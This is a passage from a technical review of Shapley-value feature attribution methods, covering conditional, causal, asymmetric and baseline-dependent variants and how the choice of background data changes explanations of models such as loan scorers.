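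- An encoder turns a complete row into a probability distribution over a few hidden variables.
- A decoder turns values of the hidden variables back into a row.
- A masked encoder sees only the known features and learns to produce the same distribution as the full encoder.

To fill in missing features, the masked encoder maps the known ones to a distribution over hidden values, and the decoder turns samples from that distribution into feature values. Training does not involve the model being explained, so an analyst can reuse the networks for any model built on the same data.

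### Learning the averages directly

Conditional SHAP needs only the average prediction for each coalition. An average is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error, so a regression that predicts f(x) from the known features alone will approximate v(S) without sampling any missing values.

Frye and colleagues train one neural network, g, to estimate v(S). During training they repeatedly pick a row and a random coalition, replace the missing features with −1 (a value that never occurs in the data), and adjust the network to reduce (f(x) − g(x_S))². They draw the coalitions with the same weights as in the Shapley formula. Once trained, g returns its estimate for any coalition in a single step, but each new model to be explained requires a new network.

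The same squared error gives a way to compare estimators when nobody knows the true values. Its average over held-out data splits into two parts:

average of (f(x) − v̂(S))² = average of (v(S) − v̂(S))² + a constant

where v̂(S) is the estimate. The constant reflects how much the prediction varies once only some features are known, and it is the same for every estimator.

Frye and colleagues compared their two methods on four datasets, and the masked network had the lower error on each. On the drug data, the errors were 0.0634 for marginal sampling, 0.0536 for the generative model and 0.0441 for the masked network. Exact matching gave 0.0436, the best possible value, so the three methods were about 0.020, 0.010 and 0.0005 from the true averages. The generative model removed only about half of this error in marginal sampling. The masked network also needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations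 for the same precision.

An analyst can also train a separate regression for each coalition except the empty and full ones, which need none. Ten features already require 1,022 models, so this is easier with simple regressions than with large neural networks.

### Accuracy in simulations

Researchers know the distribution of the features in simulated data, so they can calculate the exact conditional attributions. These attributions are the target in all of the following experiments.

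Aas and colleagues used three kinds of distribution for their three-feature tests: normal, skewed with heavy tails, and a mixture of two separate clusters. For each, they explained a linear model and a boosted-tree model, training on 2,000 rows at a time and explaining 1,000 inputs in total. The Gaussian method was generally best for normal features, and the distance-weighted method was best for clusters. All the conditional methods beat marginal sampling except when the features were nearly independent.

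Their hardest test had ten skewed, heavy-tailed features, with a distribution chosen to resemble a real mortgage dataset. The mean absolute errors of the attributions were:

| How missing features were filled in | Error |
|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 1.182 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Distance-weighted rows | 0.307 |
| Distance-weighted for up to three known features, copula above that | 0.236 |
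| Distance-weighted for up to three known features, Gaussian above that | 0.199 |

The best combination had about one-sixth the error of marginal sampling. Tree SHAP's error, 1.181, was barely lower than marginal sampling's. The copula did worse than the plain Gaussian method even though the features were far from normal, so a more flexible assumption is not always safer.

Chen and colleagues (2022) wrote that methods for estimating conditional Shapley values needed systematic comparison. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) provided one in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, which covered most of the methods above and several regression methods. Their main simulations used eight normally distributed features, with correlations between neighbouring features of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. They trained on 1,000 rows and explained 250 predictions from models that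 ranged from a linear one to nonlinear ones with interactions.

Methods that assumed the right distribution usually performed best. For normally distributed features, these were the Gaussian method and similar methods. When Olsen and colleagues used the skewed Burr distribution instead, a method that assumed a Burr distribution ranked first, a variational autoencoder was generally second, and the Gaussian method ranked lower than before. Separate regressions improved as the correlations rose, especially if the regressions had a similar form to the model being explained.

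Marginal sampling was accurate when the features were independent and often the worst method when they were strongly dependent. It did relatively better with only 100 training rows, because the other methods had too little data to learn the dependence. Marginal sampling may therefore be a reasonable way to estimate conditional SHAP values when the dataset is small and the features are weakly correlated.

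### The cost of conditional attributions

Conditional SHAP has a reputation for being slow, but the time depends heavily on the method. Olsen and colleagues timed the explanation of 250 predictions from a nonlinear eight-feature model on a laptop processor:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 36 minutes |
| Gaussian | 37 minutes |
| Gaussian copula | 41 minutes |
| Decision tree per coalition | 14 minutes |
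| Variational autoencoder | 39 minutes |
| Projection pursuit regression per coalition | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| Random forest per coalition | 59 minutes |
| Frye's masked network | 14 hours |

Marginal sampling took almost as long as the Gaussian method because both spent nearly all their time running the explained model about 15.9 million times. With a fast linear model, the same number of runs took around three seconds. Regression methods avoid these runs and spend their time on training. Projection pursuit, which adds up smooth functions of weighted sums of the features, produced all 250 explanations in about half a second once trained. The masked network was slow mainly because Olsen and colleagues trained it many times to choose its settings.

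Adding features greatly increases the computation required. Olsen and colleagues tested the methods on census data with 14 features, which have 16,382 coalitions besides the empty and full ones. Using a separate boosted-tree regression for each coalition took 35 days of processor time, and using separate random forests took 98 days. The variational autoencoder took five and a half days. Several methods that train one regression on every combination of person and coalition ran out of memory, because 30,000 people produce 491 million combinations.

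### Tabular foundation models

In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) tried to avoid the training by using TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. TabPFN takes a table of examples and new cases with one column missing, and predicts that column in one pass without adjusting its weights. To estimate v(S), Olsen and Christensen used it to predict the explained model's output from only the features in S.

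They repeated the tests that Olsen and colleagues had run on real data. The next table shows the squared error defined earlier, where lower is better. The units differ between datasets, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. For TabPFN, the table shows the best result among the versions that handled each coalition separately.

| Data | Average correlation | Marginal sampling | Best earlier method | TabPFN |
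|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 7 features | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Abalone, 8 features | 0.89 | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes, 10 features | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine, 11 features | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Census income, 14 features | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

On the abalone data, where eight features are used to predict the age of shellfish, TabPFN took about 4 minutes and the best earlier method took almost 12 hours. On the census data, TabPFN took between about 11 hours and 3 days, depending on the version, compared with 35 days. These times overstate the speedup because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the earlier methods ran on ordinary processors.

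Olsen and Christensen conclude that where TabPFN is not the best method, it is only marginally worse. That seems fair for the census data but not for the wine data, where TabPFN's error was almost twice that of separate random forests and not much below that of marginal sampling. The model being explained on the wine data was also a random forest, whose predictions change in steps, and TabPFN does better with smooth models.

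Giving TabPFN the full table once and marking whole columns as missing for each coalition worked badly with every version, probably because its training data rarely contained entirely missing columns. Adding examples with the right columns missing helped a lot, but handling each coalition separately still worked better overall.

None of these errors shows how accurate any one person's attributions are. The constant in the squared error is unknown for most real data, so the criterion can rank methods but cannot measure how close the best one is to the truth. It also measures errors in v(S), which may cancel out or add up across coalitions in the final attributions. In their simulations, Olsen and colleagues found that methods ranked very similarly by error in v(S) and by error in the attributions.

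*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* adds confidence intervals, but only for a feature's average importance across a population. The method also bounds the error from assuming the wrong copula. In a simulation with 500 rows, its 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of runs, depending on the feature. But the simulated features were independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP had the same target, and the simulation did not test how well the copula models dependence.

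## Causal versions: missing features drawn from a causal graph

Neither marginal nor conditional SHAP considers which features cause which. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, illustrate the problem with a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Suppose only education is known. Marginal SHAP draws seniority from all employees, which ignores education's effect on seniority. Conditional SHAP draws both seniority and age from employees with the same education. This accounts for the effect on seniority, but it also gives education credit for what it reveals about age, even though education does not affect age.

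Education is correlated with both seniority and age, but the correlations do not show which one education affects. Causal versions of SHAP therefore need a causal graph, which the analyst supplies or estimates.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues define the value function as

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Causal versions apply the do() operator to the real features, whereas Janzing and colleagues apply it only to the model's inputs. Setting the known features therefore shifts the distribution of any features they affect, while all others keep their usual distribution.

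For the loan applicant with income and savings of 1, v(income) is 2 under every graph because the model ignores savings. Only v(savings) depends on the causal assumptions:

| Causal graph | v(savings) | Attribution of income | Attribution of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income affects savings | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Savings affect income | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| A hidden common cause affects both | 0 | 2 | 0 |
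| Each affects the other | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

If savings affect income, perhaps through investment returns, setting savings to 1 raises the expected score to 1.6, just as observing savings of 1 does. If income affects savings, or if age affects both, setting savings to 1 leaves income unchanged.

These results match either marginal or conditional SHAP, but causal Shapley values can also differ from both. For f = income + savings, marginal and conditional SHAP both give this applicant 1 for each feature. If savings affect income, the causal values are 0.6 for income and 1.4 for savings, because savings get some credit for their effect on income, while income has no effect on savings.

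Heskes and colleagues split each feature's contribution into two parts. When a feature becomes known, they first put its value into the model while the missing features keep their previous distribution. The resulting change in the average prediction is the direct effect. They then let the missing features respond to the new value, and the further change is the indirect effect. Marginal SHAP omits this second step. In the loan example with savings affecting income, the 0.8 for savings is entirely indirect and the 1.2 for income is entirely direct.

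### Working with a partial causal order

Few analysts know the full causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues instead ask them to sort the features into groups and put the groups in causal order. For each group, the analyst also states whether its features are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another.

The algorithm then goes through the groups in order, drawing each group's missing features given the values in earlier groups. It also conditions on the known features in the same group if the group's members affect one another, but not if they share a hidden cause.

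Marginal and conditional SHAP are both special cases of this scheme in which all features are in one group. The result is marginal SHAP if the features share a hidden common cause, and conditional SHAP if they influence one another. Anyone who interprets either version as describing causes among the real features is therefore making the corresponding assumption, and neither assumption is likely to hold for a whole dataset.

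Heskes and colleagues tested their bicycle example on real rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. Their boosted-tree model used a time trend, two seasonal variables and four weather variables, grouped in that causal order. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, when the temperature was about 13 degrees. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day, which is low for that month, and 6,241 for the December day, which is high. Marginal SHAP attributed both predictions mostly to temperature, while causal Shapley values also attributed part of them to season and explained the two days differently.

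The causal explanation seems more natural to someone who wants to know why a December day was busy. Heskes and colleagues support this view with psychological research suggesting that people explain an event by comparing it with what is normal in its context. But they did not test the explanations with users, and they call for studies that do.

Causal knowledge can also make little difference. In a second test, on predicting dementia or mild cognitive impairment, the features were only weakly dependent, and the marginal and causal attributions were similar.

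### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye and colleagues reweight the orders in which features are added because they object to the symmetry condition. If two features carry identical information and one causes the other, an analyst may prefer to give all the credit to the cause.

Frye and colleagues' main scheme puts causes before their effects and uses the conditional value function. In the loan example, if savings affect income, savings come first and add 1.6, and income then adds 0.4. If income affects savings, income comes first and adds 2, and savings add nothing. They also describe the opposite scheme, which puts effects first and so favours immediate causes over root causes.

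They tested the main scheme on census data with a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features and averaged the attributions over the dataset. Sex had a relatively small value under ordinary conditional SHAP but the largest asymmetric value, about 3% of the model's accuracy. They attribute this to sex predicting marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model also uses. The model was right 85% of the time, compared with 76% for always guessing the more common class.

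This approach requires very little causal knowledge, but an ordering leaves out some causal information that matters. If a hidden common cause links income and savings, neither has to come first. The asymmetric method then averages over both orders and gives them 1.2 and 0.8, the same as conditional SHAP. Savings get credit even though changing them would not change income. Heskes and colleagues criticise the method for this, and their value function avoids the problem.

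Asymmetric and causal Shapley values can be combined, since the first changes the weights on the feature orders and the second changes how missing features are drawn. With a complete causal order and no hidden causes, asymmetric values are the same whether the known features are observed or set by intervention. The known features then always come before the missing ones, so both approaches draw the missing features from the same distribution. Heskes and colleagues think asymmetric values may suit events with a clear order in time, where people tend to blame the root cause.

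### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

Causal Shapley values explain the model's output f. Jung and colleagues proposed a related method in 2022, do-Shapley, which explains the real outcome Y:

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

If a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales, causal Shapley values can credit ice cream sales because the model uses them, while do-Shapley gives them zero credit. But if savings help people repay loans, do-Shapley credits savings even when the bank's model never uses them.

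Do-Shapley attributions add up to E[Y | do(x)] − E[Y], the average outcome if people were given the applicant's feature values minus the overall average outcome. The applicant's own outcome can differ from E[Y | do(x)]. Parafita and colleagues show that this difference can be attributed to random noise if the noise is added to the effect of the outcome's direct causes and no hidden cause links the outcome to the features.

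The original method needs a separate formula for each coalition, and sometimes several fitted models to evaluate it. Parafita and colleagues instead train one model of the whole causal system and simulate every intervention with it. They also skip redundant coalitions. For example, if A affects Y only through B, setting A has no effect on Y once B is set, so {A, B} has the same value as {B}.

In their tests on random graphs with a tenth of the possible arrows, this left about 10% of the coalitions to evaluate as the number of features grew. The saving was smaller in a test with 100 features and sampled orders, where the running time fell from 26 minutes to 21.

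For some graphs with hidden causes, v(S) cannot be determined from observational data. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) shows that an analyst can check for this by testing each feature alone instead of every coalition.

### Causal SHAP: a graph estimated from data

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to remove the need for an expert's graph. Their method has four steps:

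1. The PC algorithm starts with links between all variables, removes those between variables that are independent given some of the others, and works out the direction of some of the remaining links.
2. A second algorithm, IDA, uses regression to estimate the strength of each link. Multiplying the strengths along each path from a feature to the outcome, and adding up the paths, gives the feature's total effect.
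3. The method draws missing features from the estimated graph, as causal Shapley values do.
4. It multiplies each attribution by the feature's share of the total effects, then rescales the results to add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

The fourth step mixes two targets, because the weights measure effects on the real outcome while the attributions are meant to explain the model. A feature with no causal path to the outcome gets an attribution of zero even if the model relies on it heavily, which would be a serious flaw for an auditor looking for such reliance. The rescaling can also be unstable, since it divides by the sum of the weighted attributions, which may be close to zero.

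In one simulation, smoking and stress raised both lung cancer risk and coffee drinking, while coffee had no effect on risk. Causal SHAP assigned 5.35 to smoking, 0.26 to stress and 0 to coffee. A version of SHAP that assumes independent features assigned them 3.95, 0.10 and 1.82. The reference values were 5.22 for smoking and 0.25 for stress, but Ng and colleagues computed them by running SHAP without coffee as a feature. This favours a method that assigns coffee zero, regardless of how the explained model uses it.

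They also used two medical datasets, on irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer. Here they added features to the model in order of attribution and measured how well it separated the classes (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). On the bowel data, Causal SHAP and conditional SHAP both scored 0.859, and the independent version scored 0.853. On the cancer data, Causal SHAP scored 0.627 and Kernel SHAP 0.626. The standard deviations across five runs were between 0.01 and 0.04, so these results do not show an advantage for Causal SHAP over the best alternatives.

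### DAG-SHAP: credit for arrows instead of features

If savings affect income, causal Shapley values give income 1.2 in the loan example. In one of the two orders, income is set to 1 before savings are known, so it gets credit for the part of its value that savings produced. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. Asymmetric values avoid this problem, but they always measure a cause's contribution before its effects are known, so the cause gets no credit for the way it combines with them in the model.

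DAG-SHAP treats each arrow in the graph as a player. Setting an arrow fixes the value that one feature passes to another feature or to the model, without changing the other arrows. Arrows into a feature must come before arrows out of it. A feature's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its outgoing arrows.

In the loan example, DAG-SHAP, like asymmetric values, gives income 0.4 and savings 1.6 if savings affect income, and gives income 2 and savings 0 if income affects savings. The methods can differ when the model combines features, because a cause's arrow to the model may come after its effect's arrow.

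*Shapley Flow* (2020) had already assigned credit to the graph's arrows, partly because features lose importance when their effects are also in the graph. Sun and colleagues argue that Shapley Flow treats features in the middle of the graph as only passing on the influence of their causes. DAG-SHAP also gives these features credit for their own variation.

In their worked example, X₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, and X₂ equals X₁ plus noise that is also uniform between 0 and 1. The model outputs the larger of X₁ and X₂, and the input being explained is (1, 2). They report attributions of 3/2 for X₁ and 1/2 for X₂ under DAG-SHAP, compared with 3/4 and 5/4 under causal Shapley values. They conclude that X₁ should get the larger attribution, as it does under DAG-SHAP.

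That ranking depends on an inconsistent base value. The calculation starts from 0 but lets the noise take its average of 1/2 once X₁ is set, so X₁ gets credit for the average noise. If it starts from the average output of 1 instead, DAG-SHAP gives each feature 1/2, while causal Shapley values give X₁ 1/4 and X₂ 3/4. DAG-SHAP still gives X₁ more credit than causal Shapley values do, but it no longer ranks X₁ above X₂.

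Sun and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data, census data and a dataset on young men's wages. The table shows mean absolute errors for neural networks, which are comparable only within a column:

| Method | Simulated | Census | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal SHAP | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional SHAP | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal Shapley values | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
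| Asymmetric values | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP does best largely because of how the benchmark was built. For the benchmark, Sun and colleagues split each feature with several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, calculated asymmetric causal values for the copies, and added them up. DAG-SHAP does nearly the same thing by treating arrows as players. The errors therefore measure how far the other methods are from DAG-SHAP's own definition, not whether that definition is right.

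### cc-Shapley: setting the context but observing the feature

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, address a different problem, which arises when the outcome causes some of the features. In their example, a doctor measures blood glucose to check for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise glucose:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

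Carbohydrates and diabetes are independent, yet in the conditional attributions a large breakfast appears to make diabetes less likely. When a glucose reading is high, a large breakfast is another possible explanation, so diabetes becomes less probable. This is collider bias, in which two independent causes become correlated once their shared effect is known.

Cc-Shapley sets the other features by intervention and only observes the feature whose importance is in question. The contribution of feature j to a coalition S is

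E[ Y | x_j, do(X_S = x_S) ] − E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Setting glucose by hand breaks its link with breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates get zero attribution. Glucose keeps its attribution because its value is observed, not set, when its own importance is measured. Do-Shapley gives both features zero because neither causes diabetes. Causal Shapley values still give a high carbohydrate value a negative attribution, because the model uses carbohydrates to correct the glucose reading.

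Martin and Haufe simulated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features and an outcome, and used the DirectLiNGAM algorithm to recover the causal graph from the data. They compared one feature's regression coefficient alone with its coefficient after adding a second feature, either observed or set by intervention. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, while setting it changed the coefficient very little. They added only one feature at a time, and their simulated data had the linear effects and non-normal noise that DirectLiNGAM requires.

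They also predicted the level of one protein from seven others, using a published causal graph. Conditional attributions for one of the seven, PKC, were mixed or negative, although higher PKC on its own went with slightly higher levels of the target. Cc-Shapley attributions kept the positive relationship.

These results support using cc-Shapley to identify which measurements are associated with an outcome. It is less suitable for explaining a particular model. A good diabetes model should lower its estimate when a high reading follows a large breakfast, and an attribution of zero for carbohydrates hides that adjustment. Cc-Shapley attributions also do not generally add up to the prediction minus the base value, because the method treats the feature being scored differently from the others.

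### What a wrong graph does

The most common objection to all these methods is that the causal graph is rarely known. *Shapley Sets* (2023) cites the argument that needing a graph significantly limits the use of causal and asymmetric versions. Frye and colleagues acknowledge that a full graph is very rare in machine learning, where datasets can have thousands of features, and that algorithms for discovering graphs vary widely in performance.

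A wrong arrow can change attributions substantially. In the loan example, reversing the arrow between income and savings changes the attribution of savings from 0 to 0.8 under causal Shapley values and from 0 to 1.6 under asymmetric values or DAG-SHAP, out of a total of 2. You cannot tell which graph is right from even unlimited data on these two features, because they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8 under every graph in the table. DirectLiNGAM can find the direction in linear systems only when the noise is not normal.

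An unnecessary arrow can also do harm. Heskes and colleagues consider two independent binary features and a model that outputs 1 when they differ and 0 when they are the same. For a prediction of 1, the base value is 1/2, and each feature should get 1/4 because the model treats them alike. Now suppose the analyst adds an arrow from the first feature to the second, although the first has no effect on the second:

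| Method | Without the arrow | With the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Shapley values | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Asymmetric values | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2 |
| DAG-SHAP | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/6, 1/3 |

Causal Shapley values do not change, because the two features are independent in the data. Asymmetric values change because the arrow rules out one of the two orders, regardless of its strength. The DAG-SHAP values follow from its definition, under which the arrow rules out some orders but not all. Heskes and colleagues found the same jump in asymmetric values with trained neural networks. Causal Shapley values are therefore safer when an arrow may be weak or absent, though they are still misleading when a strong arrow points in the wrong direction.

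Evidence from estimated graphs is less clear. On the bowel data, Ng and colleagues ran Shapley Flow and asymmetric Shapley values on graphs from the same discovery algorithms that Causal SHAP uses. The two methods scored 0.827 and 0.823, below the 0.853 for the version that assumes independence. Errors in the graphs could explain the lower scores, but so could the test, which is based on how quickly features improve predictions, not on whether attributions are causally correct. The differences are also about as large as the standard deviations.

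An analyst who is unsure of the causal graph can calculate the attributions under each plausible graph. For the loan applicant, the causal Shapley value for savings ranges from 0 to 0.8 across these graphs, so the analyst cannot tell from the data and the model alone whether savings should get any credit. If the analyst knew that savings do not affect income, the value would be 0, whether income affects savings or a hidden cause affects both.

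## Choosing the reference input or background group

A causal graph can show how missing features respond to the known ones, but the bank must still choose whom to compare the applicant with. The loan example has so far used all applicants, whose average score is 0. Suppose the bank instead uses only approved applicants as background data, and they have a mean income of 1.5 and an average score of 3. The base value then rises to 3. Income's attribution is still its coefficient times its distance from the background mean, so it is now 2 × (1 − 1.5) = −1.

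| Reference | Base value | Income | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, mean income 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Approved applicants, mean income 1.5 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| One customer with income 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| One customer with income 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, but income raises the score compared with the average applicant and lowers it compared with the average approved one. *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) uses the same formula for a linear model of prices and trades, so an input's attribution there also depends on its average in the background sample.

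### Attributions as comparisons

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly argue that users should choose the background group to fit their question. If grading software gives a student's work a B+, the student probably wants to know what separates it from an A−. The background group should then contain only work that received an A−.

Their main example is a model that predicts whether borrowers on the Lending Club platform will default. It gave one high-income applicant a score of 0.28, too high for a lender that accepts the safest 15% of applications. Merrick and Taly explained the score against all applications and then against only the accepted ones:

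| | All applications | Accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Credit score, income and debt seem irrelevant when the applicant is compared with the whole population, but they account for 0.07 of a gap of about 0.23 when the comparison is with successful applicants. An applicant who wanted to know how they differed from successful applicants would miss these reasons if the lender used the whole population. The number of recently opened accounts is the main reason in both comparisons, so a rejection letter that gave only that reason would not change.

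*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) also assumes that people who ask for an explanation have a contrasting outcome in mind, and calls the reference distribution the "trickiest component" to evaluate.

### Baseline Shapley and its uniqueness theorem

The simplest reference is a single input. Sundararajan and Najmi call this version Baseline Shapley. For a baseline x′, the value function is

v(S) = f( x_S, x′_R )

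so every missing feature takes its baseline value. A feature that has the same value in the explained input and the baseline always gets an attribution of zero, because switching between the two changes nothing.

Sundararajan and Najmi proved a uniqueness theorem whose conditions, unlike those of Shapley's theorem, concern the model f instead of v. They treat efficiency as part of the problem: the attributions must add up to f(x) − f(x′). Apart from some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is then the only method with these properties:

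- Linearity in the model.
- The dummy property.
- Symmetry: if the model treats two features alike, and they have equal values in the explained input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.
- Demand monotonicity.
- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units or zero point, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change its attribution.

The proof reduces the problem to cost sharing, which economists had already solved. It first uses scale invariance to shift and flip the features so that the baseline is zero and the explained input has no negative values. It then writes the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease when a feature increases. Each function can be treated as a cost that grows with people's demands, so a uniqueness theorem for sharing such costs, published by Friedman and Moulin in 1999, applies to both. Finally,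 the proof uses linearity to combine the two solutions.

The theorem improves on the 2017 argument, but it assumes the baseline has already been chosen. Sarpong and Commey show how attributions depend on that choice, using f = x₁ × x₂ and the explained input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 0.5. With (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1.

The conditions are also open to dispute. Demand monotonicity can be replaced with proportionality, which requires that attributions be proportional to the feature values when the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. A different method, Integrated Gradients, is then the only one that satisfies the conditions. Integrated Gradients moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the explained input and credits each feature with its share of the change in the model's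 output along the way.

Sundararajan and Najmi compare Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients on f = (x₁ + x₂)³, with x₁ = 5, x₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero for both. The output is 216. It falls to 125 when only x₂ is set to its baseline, and to 1 when only x₁ is. Baseline Shapley averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added, which gives (125 + 215)/2 = 170 to x₁ and (1 + 91)/2 = 46 to x₂. Integrated Gradients gives them 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1.

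Their other example is the minimum of two inputs, again with values of 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero. They report Baseline Shapley attributions of 2.5 and −1.5, and suggest that x₁ is trying to raise the minimum while x₂ is trying to lower it. These numbers do not follow from their definition. If a missing input equals zero, the minimum is zero until both inputs are known, and each gets 0.5. The published numbers appear only if a missing input drops out of the calculation altogether:

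| Known inputs | Missing input set to 0 | Missing input left out |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 5 | 0 | 5 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| Attributions | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 and −1.5 |

The slip does not affect the theorem, but it shows how easily "set to zero" is confused with "absent", even in a function this small.

### From one baseline to a background group

Linearity explains why marginal SHAP equals the average of the Baseline Shapley attributions for the background rows. If vₖ is the value function that uses row k as the baseline, then marginal SHAP uses

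v(S) = (1/K) × Σ vₖ(S)

and the Shapley values of an average are the average of the Shapley values. In the loan example, a background row with income r gives income an attribution of 2 × (1 − r). Averaging over the rows gives 2 × (1 − the mean of r), as before. Conditional SHAP does not break down this way, because the rows it uses change with the coalition.

An average attribution can hide large differences between comparisons with individual reference inputs. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour. The hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3, but it had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons, positive against some hours and negative against others. They recommend checking the spread of attributions before relying on the mean.

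Another suggestion is to group the background rows that give similar attributions. In one test, a census model gave a well-educated person a surprisingly low chance of earning over $50,000. Capital gains had an average attribution of −0.03 across all the background rows, but −0.70 in one group that contained 4.4% of them. The overall average did not show that the main thing this person lacked, compared with the people in that group, was investment profits.

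A poorly chosen background can also do the reverse. When Merrick and Taly drew every feature uniformly from its range of possible values, capital gains received an attribution of −0.79 and the other features received almost none. More than 90% of the people in the data have no capital gains, but a uniform draw almost never produces exactly zero, so the explanation compared the person with a background in which almost everyone had capital gains.

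An explanation can depend on which background rows are sampled, as well as on the population they come from. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists filling in missing features from background data as one cause of differing explanations for the same case.

### Holding unchangeable features fixed

An applicant who was denied a loan may have little use for an explanation based on age. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a baseline that has the applicant's own values for every feature they cannot change. Those features then receive zero attribution, and the whole difference in score between the applicant and the baseline is attributed to features they can change, such as education.

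The explanation gives useful advice only if the reader knows which baseline the bank used. If the model penalises older applicants, a baseline of the same age as the applicant hides the penalty completely. An auditor looking for age discrimination needs a baseline of a different age, so the same explanation cannot serve both the applicant and the auditor.

### Counterfactual backgrounds

Even accepted applicants may be a poor comparison if most of them are homeowners with long credit histories and the rejected applicant has neither a home nor a long credit history. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces CF-SHAP, which builds a separate background for each person from similar people who got the other decision. The paper's tests used the 100 nearest training cases with a different prediction as the background, with distance measured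 by the features' percentiles.

A particular concern is features that look good only against the general population. For example, a rejected applicant's debts may be lower than average, so ordinary SHAP counts them in the applicant's favour. But similar applicants who were approved may have had even lower debts, so reducing debt could still be the best way to get approved.

CF-SHAP also reports a direction for each feature. The advice is to increase the applicant's value if the background mean is higher and to decrease it if the mean is lower. The attribution alone does not provide this direction, because a positive contribution to rejection could come from a value that is too high or too low.

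To test the method, Albini and colleagues simulated applicants who follow the advice:

1. The applicant changes only the few features that contributed most to the rejection.
2. Each feature moves in the recommended direction, by random relative amounts in the main test.
3. The movement continues until the model changes its decision.
4. The cost is the total change in percentiles, so moving from the 40th to the 60th percentile costs 0.2.

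The experiments used two loan datasets and one on wine quality, with up to 4,000 rejected cases from each. CF-SHAP led to a smaller change more often than a larger one, compared with using backgrounds drawn from the whole training set, from cases with the other label, or from cases with the other prediction. This advantage tended to grow when more features could change.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the background, though. CF-SHAP supplied directions specific to each person, while the other versions used one direction per feature for everyone, based on the feature's correlation with the outcome in the training data. Better directions could explain part of CF-SHAP's advantage. The simulation also lets applicants change features independently, whereas paying off a debt with savings would change two at once, and it measures success by the model's decision.

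### Neighbourhood backgrounds

Some users want to know how the model behaves near the explained input, regardless of the decisions neighbouring cases received. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which marginal SHAP does not show this. The model outputs 2x₂² if x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise, so its output jumps when x₁ crosses zero. With x₂ = 2 and independent standard normal features, marginal SHAP gives x₁ an attribution of 3.75 at every positive value, whether x₁ is 0.01, which is close to the jump, or 3, which is not.

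Neighbourhood SHAP weights each background row by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the row's distance from the explained input on the missing features, so replacement values close to the ones they replace count more. The distance-weighted estimator for conditional SHAP measures distance on the known features instead.

The method approaches ordinary marginal SHAP as the bandwidth σ grows, while shrinking σ eventually makes the neighbours identical to the explained input, and every attribution approaches zero. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths, which needs no extra runs of the model because only the weights change. They warn that narrow bandwidths give noisy results where data are sparse, and that distances become less meaningful with many features.

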